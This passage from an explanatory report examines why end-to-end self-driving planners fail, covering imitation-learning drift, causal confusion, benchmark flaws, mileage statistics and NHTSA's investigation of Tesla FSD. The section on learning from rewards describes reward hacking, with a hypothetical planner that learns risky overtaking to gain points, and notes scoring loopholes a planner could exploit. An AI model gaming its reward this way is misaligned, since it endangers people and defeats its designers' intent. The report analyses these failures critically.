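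A worst-case bound doesn't predict how a particular planner will drive or how often it will crash. A real car that is ten centimetres off course may well steer back, because the images there still look much like the training data, but the derivation assumes it never recovers. The bound also becomes uninformative on longer drives. At 1,000 steps with the same error rate, it reaches 1,000, which is the maximum possible for any drive of that length.

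### Training on the planner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a planner on expert driving, let it drive, and record the states it reaches. They ask the expert for the right action in each state, add these answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. The planner thus gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

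This leads to a lower bound on the cost. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the planner's error rate in the states that it reaches itself, and let $u$ be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine handing the drive to the expert one step earlier each time, starting from the end. Each change removes one possible mistake, which on average adds at most $u\varepsilon$. After $T$ changes the expert is driving the whole way, so

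$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With $u = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost is at most 0.1, and doubling the length of the drive only doubles that limit. But the two calculations use different error rates. A planner that errs once in 1,000 steps on human drives may err far more often in the states it reaches itself, and DAgger has to reduce that second rate. The bound also stays linear only if an expert could recover from the planner's mistakes. If a single mistake can put the car in front of a lorry, no expert can undo it, and $u$ may be as large as $T$.

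Finding an expert to correct the planner is also difficult. In a simulator, a program with access to the true position of every object can supply the corrections. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out that on real roads, valid corrections are hard to obtain at scale, and some of the states a planner reaches are much harder to recover from than others.

Engineers can instead create the mistakes artificially. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo trained a planner called *ChauffeurNet* on 30 million examples of real driving, about 60 days' worth, and found that pure imitation was not enough. The planner isn't end-to-end because its input is a drawn top-down view of the scene, but that view made the examples easy to alter. The researchers moved the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They also added training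 penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

In 20 simulated tests, the car started off-centre as it approached a bend. The planner trained by plain imitation never recovered. A planner trained with the altered examples but no extra penalties recovered in half the tests, all at the lower starting speeds, and the two best versions recovered every time. However, altering a camera image is much harder than altering a drawn scene, because the whole street has to be redrawn from the new position.

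Researchers can now do this by reconstructing real streets with neural networks. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes retraining openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in such reconstructions. Compared with retraining on recordings alone, this closed-loop training cut the number of test scenes with turns in which the car left its route from 21 to 3, and the number of scenes that ended off the road from 14 to 6. Training for longer on the recordings gave the lowest displacement error among comparable versions, meaning the planner's paths were closest to the human ones, but it added the most at-fault failures.

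Other recent papers also attribute gains to training on the planner's own driving. In *OPTED* (2026), a teacher corrects two existing planners as they drive. Their scores over the test scenes rose from 26.5% to 41.8% and from 3.9% to 37.1%, and both did better than with further behaviour cloning on the same training budget. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) adapts DAgger to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and reports consistent gains in the CARLA simulator. But the method needs the simulator to generate images, and its expert assumes that nearby road users will not react over the next few moments. A correction that is safe under this assumption may be wrong at a busy merge, where the gap depends on how the other driver responds.

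### Cues that accompany the right action

A planner can also learn to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks. One receives images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. "Brake when the light is on" fits the driver's recorded actions almost perfectly, so the network can learn that rule and ignore pedestrians. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking. The other network, which has the dashboard masked out, has to use pedestrians as its cue and drives well.

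Extra information about the car's past can have the same effect. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two networks of the same design, one of which also received the car's past positions. The network with past positions predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network, and covered about half the distance. The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but other driving studies had also found that adding history made networks trained to imitate human drivers perform worse.

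Bansal and colleagues describe how a planner can fail at a stop sign. Recorded cars slow down as they approach one, so a network can learn to stop when its recent positions show that it is already slowing. When it drives by itself and hasn't begun to slow, it never stops. Held-out recordings don't expose this problem because they contain the same correlations as the training data, which is also why a planner can score well in open-loop tests from its ego status alone.

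To fix this, they deleted the past positions from half of the training examples, so that the network had to learn to stop from other inputs. In 20 simulated scenarios, the finished planner stopped when the sign was there and kept driving when they removed it. This is good evidence that it used the sign. But they made the same deletions for every version they compared, including the plain imitator, so the tests don't show how much the deletions helped.

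### Why a stopped car stays stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) identified a common case of causal confusion called the inertia problem. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while its camera records four images a second. The right action is to stay still in the first 119 images, and the driver pulls away in the last. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, stay still" is right 99.2% of the time without using the traffic light, but once it stops on the road, it may never start again.

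The researchers trained networks on up to 100 hours of driving in CARLA and counted the failures in which the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. More hours of the same kind of driving strengthened the misleading link between low speed and staying still.

Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which made it depend less on the speed reading. To make this prediction, its image layers had to encode visual signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and Codevilla and colleagues say this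 is not a final solution.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general method. They train one network that can work with any subset of the input factors, then run it with different subsets or ask an expert about states where the subsets lead to different actions. The subset that performs best should contain the real causes. The method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but they tested it only on simple control tasks and Atari games where they had planted the misleading cue themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the fact that in many imitation tasks the misleading cue is already known to be the previous action, which the network can work out from its history and repeat. This makes the problem easier, but the method won't remove other misleading cues, such as a shadow or a type of building.

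A more recent remedy reduces the planner's dependence on the human path. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) assumes that recorded paths contain noise unexplained by the scene, so it also uses the network's perception outputs to guide training. The planner succeeded on 48.64% of routes in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes that each contain one dangerous situation. This was well above the methods it was compared with, but still less than half. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) also finds flaws in the benchmark. For example, its navigation points can be spaced very differently from those a planner was trained on, so some failures may be due to the benchmark rather than the planner.

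No remedy yet has an independent way to decide which cues are causes. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), existing methods choose the suspect cues from learned features or from a predefined list, and methods that use a list won't correct for any cue it omits. Adding a language model doesn't clearly help either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that better closed-loop results from such models could come from new shortcuts in the language, so they don't prove that the model has learned the right causes.

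### Rare events

Even a planner that uses the right cues may have been trained on very few emergencies. Imitation learning minimises the average loss over all training examples, so an event's influence depends on how often it occurs, not on how much harm it could cause.

Suppose a network is trained on a million examples, ten of which show a person stepping out in front of the car, and its loss is 0.1 on an ordinary example and 5 on each of those ten. The ten add only $10 \times 5 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.00005$ to an average loss of about 0.1. Eliminating their loss would improve the average by 0.05%, half as much as reducing the loss on ordinary driving by 0.1%.

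A large network might manage both, but ten examples can't cover the many ways a person might step out. A bigger fleet records more emergencies, but their share of the average stays the same unless engineers select them or give them more weight. In most of Codevilla and colleagues' tests, planners trained on 10 hours of data did better than those trained on 2, 50 or 100. The planner also reacted better to the vehicle models and colours that were most common in its training data. All of that data came from a single simulated town, so the extra hours added little variety. The result suggests that more data may not help when it is repetitive, but it doesn't show that a fleet on real roads would hit the same limit.

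Adding dangerous examples to the training data doesn't always help. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that training an existing planner further on simulated collisions brought virtually no improvement and slightly worsened its overall driving. When the planner also received an estimate of collision risk from a vision-language model, its driving score rose 14.12% above the original, but a noisier version of the estimate made it drive worse. The planner needed a clear signal of when danger arose as well as more examples of it.

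Simulation can also generate encounters that no fleet has recorded. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a planner without any human trajectories. They built a fast simulator in which copies of the same planner drive all the vehicles. The planner meets new conflicts as it and its copies change, and each vehicle supplies training data. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning on exact positions, then used DAgger to train an image-based planner to imitate it. Finally, they adapted the planner's image layers to real camera data.

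They tested the result in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator. The table shows HUGSIM's driving score, out of 100, for two types of planner. The simulated data in the fourth row comes from a separate method called SimScale.

| Planner and training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, human driving | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Regression, self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
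| Scoring, human driving | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Scoring, human driving plus simulated data | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| Scoring, self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Self-play matched or beat imitation overall without any human trajectories, but most of the gain came from the medium scenes. In the extreme scenes, where more practice with rare events should help most, the scoring planner did worse with self-play and with added simulated data than with human driving alone. The simulator also draws people and vehicles as plain boxes, so a planner can learn from it how a pedestrian might move, but not that a woman whose shoulders are turned towards the road may be about to cross.

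### Learning from rewards

Closed-loop reinforcement learning addresses several of these failures. The planner trains on the situations its own errors create, a car that never pulls away earns no reward for progress, and collisions incur a large penalty even if they were rare in the recordings. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm applied this method to a vision-language-action model they had first trained by imitation. They froze the model's image and language layers and trained a small additional network to correct its planned path and speed. The reward increases with progress along the route and decreases with each violation, and a collision or running a red light ends the drive.

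The test covered 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. None of the planners trained only by imitation completed any route successfully.

| Reinforcement learning samples | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 18.43 | 0% |
| 10 million | 12.72 | 0% |
| 40 million | 25.31 | 13.89% |
| 100 million | 39.89 | 25.00% |

A small amount of reinforcement learning made the planner worse. Shi and colleagues increased the batch size as well as the number of samples with each run, so the improvement in the larger runs doesn't come from the number of samples alone. The largest run took about six days with 64 simulators in parallel. Even the best version failed on three-quarters of the routes.

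The gain was small on the shorter Bench2Drive routes, where the version built on the same language model as SimLingo succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo. It was much better at giving way (69.0% against 53.3%) but worse at obeying traffic signs (67.9% against 82.5%) and at emergency braking (83.4% against 88.3%). Its overall success rate was therefore higher even though it performed worse in situations where mistakes can kill. Shi and colleagues have not yet investigated whether the driving transfers from CARLA to a real car.

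Rendering images for training takes a lot of computation, and simulated images differ from real ones. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids rendering by using a "pseudo-simulation" that needs less computation, and reports a Bench2Drive driving score 10.29% above the previous end-to-end reinforcement learning method. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes training a planner inside a world model, a network that generates how a scene will develop. Xiaomi reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios in simulation. But if the generated traffic is unrealistic, the planner may learn to exploit behaviour that it won't meet on a real road.

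Engineers still have to express good driving as a number, whatever simulator they use. Chen and colleagues warn that the usual simple rewards for progress and avoiding collisions may encourage risky behaviour. Suppose a planner earns one point per metre and loses 50 for a collision. Overtaking a cyclist on a blind bend gains it 20 metres but carries a 10% risk of a crash. The expected gain is $20 - 0.1 \times 50 = 15$ points, so the planner learns to overtake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system maximises its reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that even carefully considered rewards often lead to it.

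*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two loopholes in a driving score based on human ratings. The score checks the planned position only at three and five seconds, so a planner could swerve in between without losing points. It also compares the plan with up to three rated trajectories and counts only the best result, so a planner can specialise in whichever is easiest to match. The version used for training checks the position every second and combines the rated trajectories using weights that the planner can't influence. These changes close both loopholes, but the score may have others.

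*Lao Siji* describes a score that fails to reward correct driving. Making openpilot stop exactly where the human driver had stopped, and for exactly as long, did not clearly improve its score. The scoring program ignores traffic lights, so stopping at a red light earns nothing. The surrounding traffic also replays a recording and can't react, so if the car stops correctly but pulls away slightly late, the vehicle behind drives into it.

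## Why do good test scores not prove a planner safe?

A planner can score well in an open-loop test without using a camera. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network whose only inputs were 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. On nuScenes, its planned positions were on average 0.29 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, two leading camera-based planners. Its plans overlapped with another road user 0.19% of the time, compared with 0.14% for VAD and 0.31% for UniAD. The difference from VAD amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

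In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a stricter network, Ego-MLP. They removed the past positions from its input because a human driver had produced them, and they scored every planner with the same code. They also measured how often a plan crosses the edge of the road.

| Planner | Main inputs | Displacement error | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
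|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry straight on | Current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | Ego status | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

The blind network matches the best planners on the two usual measures and does worse only on the new measure.

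The main reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving. If a car is travelling at a steady 10 m/s, a network can predict that it will be 30 metres ahead in three seconds without seeing the street. Ego status also reflects reactions that the human driver has already begun, such as slowing for a stop sign. The command contains part of the answer too, because Zhai and colleagues, following common practice, set it to "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. The scenes that do require a camera have little effect on the average. A plan that runs someone over in one sample raises the collision rate by about 0.02 percentage points.

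A planner with cameras may still make little use of them. When Li and colleagues blanked all of VAD's camera images, its object detection failed completely, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

The collision rate is also flawed. The usual code for calculating it divides the scene into half-metre squares, and Zhai and colleagues found that it recorded collisions in about 2% of the human drives, none of which had hit anything. Designers can also lower the rate in ways that make a plan more dangerous. UniAD has an optional last step that moves the path away from other road users. In Li and colleagues' test, this step cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of kerb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%.

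Displacement error is more informative in harder scenes. In the varied traffic of *DriveE2E* (2025), the blind network had the largest displacement error of the planners tested and also drove worst in closed loop, with a success rate of 1%. But displacement error is a poor guide to how well camera-based planners drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between displacement error and the closed-loop driving score, though a weak correlation could have gone undetected in such a small sample.

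### Scoring what a plan would do

*NAVSIM* (2024) replaced distance from the human path with an estimate of what would happen if the car followed the plan. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simple simulation then moves the car along it while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

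$$\mathrm{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. $DAC$ is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. The other terms cover progress along the route ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$), and each lies between 0 and 1. $EP$ is the car's progress relative to what the rule-based planner could safely achieve with exact knowledge of the scene.

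Take the woman at the zebra crossing again, with invented values. A plan that stops for her makes less progress, say 0.6, but is otherwise perfect:

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5(0.6) + 5(1) + 2(1)}{12} = 0.83$$

A plan that drives on smoothly and hits her gets full marks for progress and comfort, but $NC$ is zero:

$$0 \times 1 \times \frac{5(1) + 5(0) + 2(1)}{12} = 0$$

Without the multiplication, the second plan would have earned 0.58.

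The benchmark's designers removed scenes in which a car could score above 0.8 just by holding its speed and heading, to stop blind planners from doing well. On the remaining scenes, that strategy scores 20.6 out of 100, a network given only ego status scores 65.6, and the original camera-based planners score about 84. Human drivers score 94.8, and *Driving on Registers* (January 2026) reports 94.6 for its planner DrivoR when trained with added simulated data.

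This doesn't mean that DrivoR drives almost as well as a person. The designers also removed scenes in which the human scored below 0.8, which raised the human average. A serious violation zeroes the score only for its own scene, and the published figure is an average over about 12,000 scenes. Over 100 scenes, a planner that scores 1 in 94 and crashes in the other six averages 0.94, reported as 94, and so does a planner that scores 0.94 in every scene without crashing. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting dataset averages into the formula and expecting to get the overall score. The separate collision score, $NC$, is more informative. DrivoR averaged 99.1, compared with 100 for the human drivers, so it caused a collision in roughly one or two of every 100 four-second scenes.

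In NAVSIM, the planner never has to react to the results of its own plan, which is why *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the test as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based measures. NAVSIM's original score ignores traffic lights and stop signs. It also doesn't count some collisions from behind as the ego vehicle's fault, so a planner loses little for braking sharply in front of another car.

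### Starting from the wrong place

The second version of NAVSIM tests whether a planner can recover when it is not where a human driver would have been. It also uses an extended score, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives as

$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TL \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,C + 2\,EC}{16}$$

Driving in the wrong direction ($DDC$) or running a red light ($TL$) can now also reduce the score to zero. The average now also includes lane keeping ($LK$) and a further measure of comfort ($EC$).

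Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe how the test works. The planner first plans four seconds from a real scene. Before the test, the researchers have already reconstructed the street and rendered images from other places where the car might end up, at half-metre intervals to either side of the human driver's position. The planner makes a new plan from each of these places, and its score $s_2^i$ there counts for more if the place $x^i$ is close to where its own first plan ended, $\hat{x}$:

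$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}^i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose there are three such places, at 0, 0.5 and 1 metre from the end of the first plan. With the default $\sigma^2$ of 0.1 and distances in metres, their weights are 77%, 22% and under 1%. If the planner scores 0.9 on the first plan and 0.9 from the nearest place, but crashes and scores 0 from the other two, its final score is $0.9 \times 0.77 \times 0.9$, or about 0.63.

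A small shift in the car's position can sharply lower a planner's score. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a planner called LTF scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions, and 44.2 on rendered images from shifted positions. Its labelling of the road and vehicles was almost equally accurate in both sets of rendered images, so the large drop came mainly from the unfamiliar positions rather than the rendering. The drop is an example, measured on real streets, of the distribution shift that affects imitation learning.

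On the public leaderboard for these harder scenes in March 2026, DrivoR scored 54.5 and the rule-based planner, which receives exact object positions and a map, scored 56.6. But researchers also report the extended score on the old NAVSIM scenes without the second stage, which is how *SparseDriveV2* reached 90.1. Cao and colleagues discourage this because they want standardised evaluation, and even small set-up differences, such as a newer software library version, can change the score.

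Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores from another simulator, nuPlan, compared with 70% for a single-stage score. All the planners received exact object positions, so the figure is weak evidence about planners that work from camera images. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts performance on real roads. The score also waives the penalty for any violation that the human driver committed in the same scene. This prevents unfair penalties, such as for crossing a line to pass an obstacle, but it can excuse bad driving.

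### Asking people to judge the plan

Scoring formulas can penalise a sensible response to an emergency. The original NAVSIM score gives zero to a driver who puts one wheel on the pavement to avoid a falling scooter, the same as for hitting the rider. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and adds that a collision measure needs labelled objects, and labelling something like a flock of birds is impractical. The paper is from Waymo, and its dataset contains 4,021 clips of rare situations. Automatic filters reduced one set of driving logs from 6.4 million miles to 6,888, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what remained.

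Expert raters scored three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10 for a critical moment in each clip. The rater feedback score depends on how closely a plan matches these rated trajectories, so a planner can do well without copying the recorded driver. On Waymo's private test set, Gagvani and colleagues report 7.765 for their small single-camera planner and 7.645 for DrivoR. DrivoR came close to the human score on NAVSIM but scored lower here than a much simpler design. The gap is small, and the figures come from the team that built the higher-scoring planner, but the result suggests that a planner's rank depends partly on the test.

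This is still an open-loop test. The raters judge a five-second plan, but the test doesn't show whether the planner would have followed it to the end.

### Letting the planner drive

In Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, the planner controls the car from start to finish while other traffic reacts. The driving score for each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every violation. According to Wang and colleagues, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores $100 \times 0.5 = 50$, the same as one that breaks no rules but gets stuck halfway. The separate success rate counts only routes completed without a violation.

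Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The table shows five of them.

| Planner | NAVSIM: no collision | NAVSIM: progress | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
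| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60.0% |

Across all eight planners, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score was 0.90, far stronger than the correlation for displacement error. Yet SafeDrive, which had the best collision figure, came only fifth in closed loop. Progress predicted the driving score better than avoiding collisions did (0.83 against 0.45). Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive drives cautiously and loses points for being slow. That is doubtful, because the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The collision figures are also too close together for a sample of eight planners to show much about their effect on the driving score.

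Among the planners that Wang and colleagues listed in May 2026, SparseDriveV2 had the highest driving score, 89.15, and DiffRefiner had the highest success rate, 71.4%. Even these leading planners failed on more than a quarter of the routes. However, each route is built around a dangerous situation, so the failure rate does not directly measure performance in ordinary driving.

Bench2Drive measures some driving that the planner doesn't control. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that the benchmark's standard controller often ignores the planner's steering and turns the car towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, UniAD scored 53.42 with this override and 19.76 without it, while VAD's score hardly changed. A program that ignored all sensors, held 5 m/s and steered towards the route points scored 48.57. The benchmark's comfort score is also misleading because, across eight planners,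 it correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the time the car spent standing still.

CARLA's streets are computer graphics, whereas *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs real streets from recordings and stages dangerous encounters modelled on Europe's official crash-avoidance tests. In these encounters, end-to-end planners that had excelled in ordinary open-loop driving showed critical flaws. The NeuroNCAP score depends on whether the car avoids the collision and, if not, on how much it slows before impact (*VaViM and VaVAM*, 2025). Late braking, which Uber's system did not attempt in Tempe, can therefore raise the score. Because the researchers choose the encounters, a collision rate in NeuroNCAP can't be converted into crashes per mile.

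### How many miles would be enough?

Road mileage avoids the problems of simulated traffic and artificial images, but fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a very long time to measure their rate. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, engineers need to drive so far that a car with a rate of $r$ would have had only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

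$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

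Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than the average human driver. Waymo's total of more than 200 million miles would fall short of that even if it included no deaths. If one death occurs, whoever is at fault, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars' death rate is less than half the human rate would take 550 million miles without a death. The miles must also be driven in conditions like those the cars will face later, since a clean record in dry, sunny cities is weak evidence of safety in snow.

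### What a new model does to old miles

The calculation assumes that the same system drives every mile. Developers regularly retrain end-to-end planners, which can change every parameter. An engineer who rewrites one braking rule in a modular planner can list the situations in which the rule applies and test those, but she has no such list after retraining an end-to-end planner. The new network may handle roundabouts better but detect cyclists at dusk less reliably.

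If a fleet drives two million miles a week and receives a new model every eight weeks, each model covers 16 million miles, far short of 275 million. Adding up the miles from successive models makes sense only if each model is at least as safe as the ones before it, which is one of the things the driving was meant to test.

Developers reply that they can run a new model through thousands of stored and simulated emergencies before releasing it, and compare it with the old model in the same scenes. They can also count less severe events, which are far more common. If human drivers have an injury crash once every million miles, a new model needs to drive only about three million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower.

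Both replies are valid within limits, and together they make it much easier to catch a model that has become clearly worse. But the test results are a weaker basis for predicting deaths. A simulator can miss a danger because its designers never thought to include it. Among human drivers, minor crashes roughly predict fatal ones because the same habits, such as speeding, cause both, but a planner might avoid nearly all minor crashes and still drive at full speed into something it has never encountered. Some evidence suggests that test results carry over between similar models. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as one family of planners received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different designs, so a developer who changes the architecture has less reason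 to rely on old results.

### Safer than which drivers?

Companies that publish crash rates have to choose a human rate to compare them with, and this choice can affect the result as much as the driving does. Waymo's comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers, who work for Waymo, matched the human figures to the robotaxis' locations, road types and vehicle types. They found that the robotaxis had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. The largest reduction, 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

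Matching makes this a much fairer comparison than one with a national average, and the effect is too large for chance to explain easily. Independent researchers can check the crash counts against the reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, although the mileage figures come from Waymo. But the study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths, since human drivers at the national rate would have caused an average of only 0.6 deaths over that distance. The result also applies to Waymo's whole system, including lidar, radar and the layer that checks each trajectory, so it is not evidence that a camera-only planner without those safeguards would be equally safe.

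Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. In late 2025, the company reported about 5 million miles between major collisions for cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compared with about 700,000 miles for the average US driver. Tesla counts a crash if the system was on within five seconds of impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. But a human was supervising throughout, and the total leaves out crashes that drivers prevented by correcting a dangerous plan in time. The figure therefore measures the driver and the software together, and can't show how often the planner would crash alone.

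The average US driver is also a poor comparison for a Tesla owner. The national figure includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, and Tesla drivers choose when to turn the system on. Suppose every car, with or without the system, crashes once per million miles in cities and once per 4 million miles on motorways. If ordinary drivers split their miles evenly between cities and motorways, they crash once every 1.6 million miles. If owners use the system for motorways 90% of the time, they crash once every 3.1 million miles with it on. The system appears almost twice as safe even though it has prevented no crashes. A fairer test would compare the same Tesla models on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off, and would also report how often drivers had to take over.

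## What have crashes and investigations shown?

In the United States, much of the public evidence on why particular cars crashed comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that investigates vehicle defects. A standing order requires makers of automated driving systems to report certain crashes to the agency. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation of whether there may be a defect. If the evidence suggests the problem may be real and significant, it moves to an engineering analysis. It can then force a recall, or close the case without finding a defect.

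NHTSA's cases concern cars on US roads, so they provide no evidence about how Wayve's taxis in London or Chinese planners have performed. Two of the cases cover almost every Tesla equipped with FSD. One concerns the system's failures of detection in poor visibility, and the other concerns unlawful manoeuvres whose cause is harder to trace.

### Glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. A car that depends on cameras needs software that detects when their view is too poor and warns the driver in time. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

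On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla filed its crash report seven months later and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the day after filing. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after four crashes. It had identified nine crashes by 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, and only the first was fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

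In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's files showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

A missed vehicle is a perception error, and this is the strongest evidence of one in the FSD investigations. But the choice of speed matters too. Suppose glare cuts the distance at which the system can detect a stopped car to 15 metres. With braking at 7 m/s² and no delay, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

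$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 7 \times 15} \approx 14.5 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 52 km/h. If it is travelling at 20 m/s, it will still hit the stopped car at about 14 m/s, even if it detects the car at the first possible moment. A human driver dazzled by low sun can slow down without knowing what is ahead. A planner can do the same only if it has some measure of how poor its view is, and the degradation detection system often failed to recognise that the view was poor.

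Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed, so even by the company's own analysis, most of them would probably have happened anyway. In April 2025, Tesla said that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Almost a year later, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the method or which cars had it.

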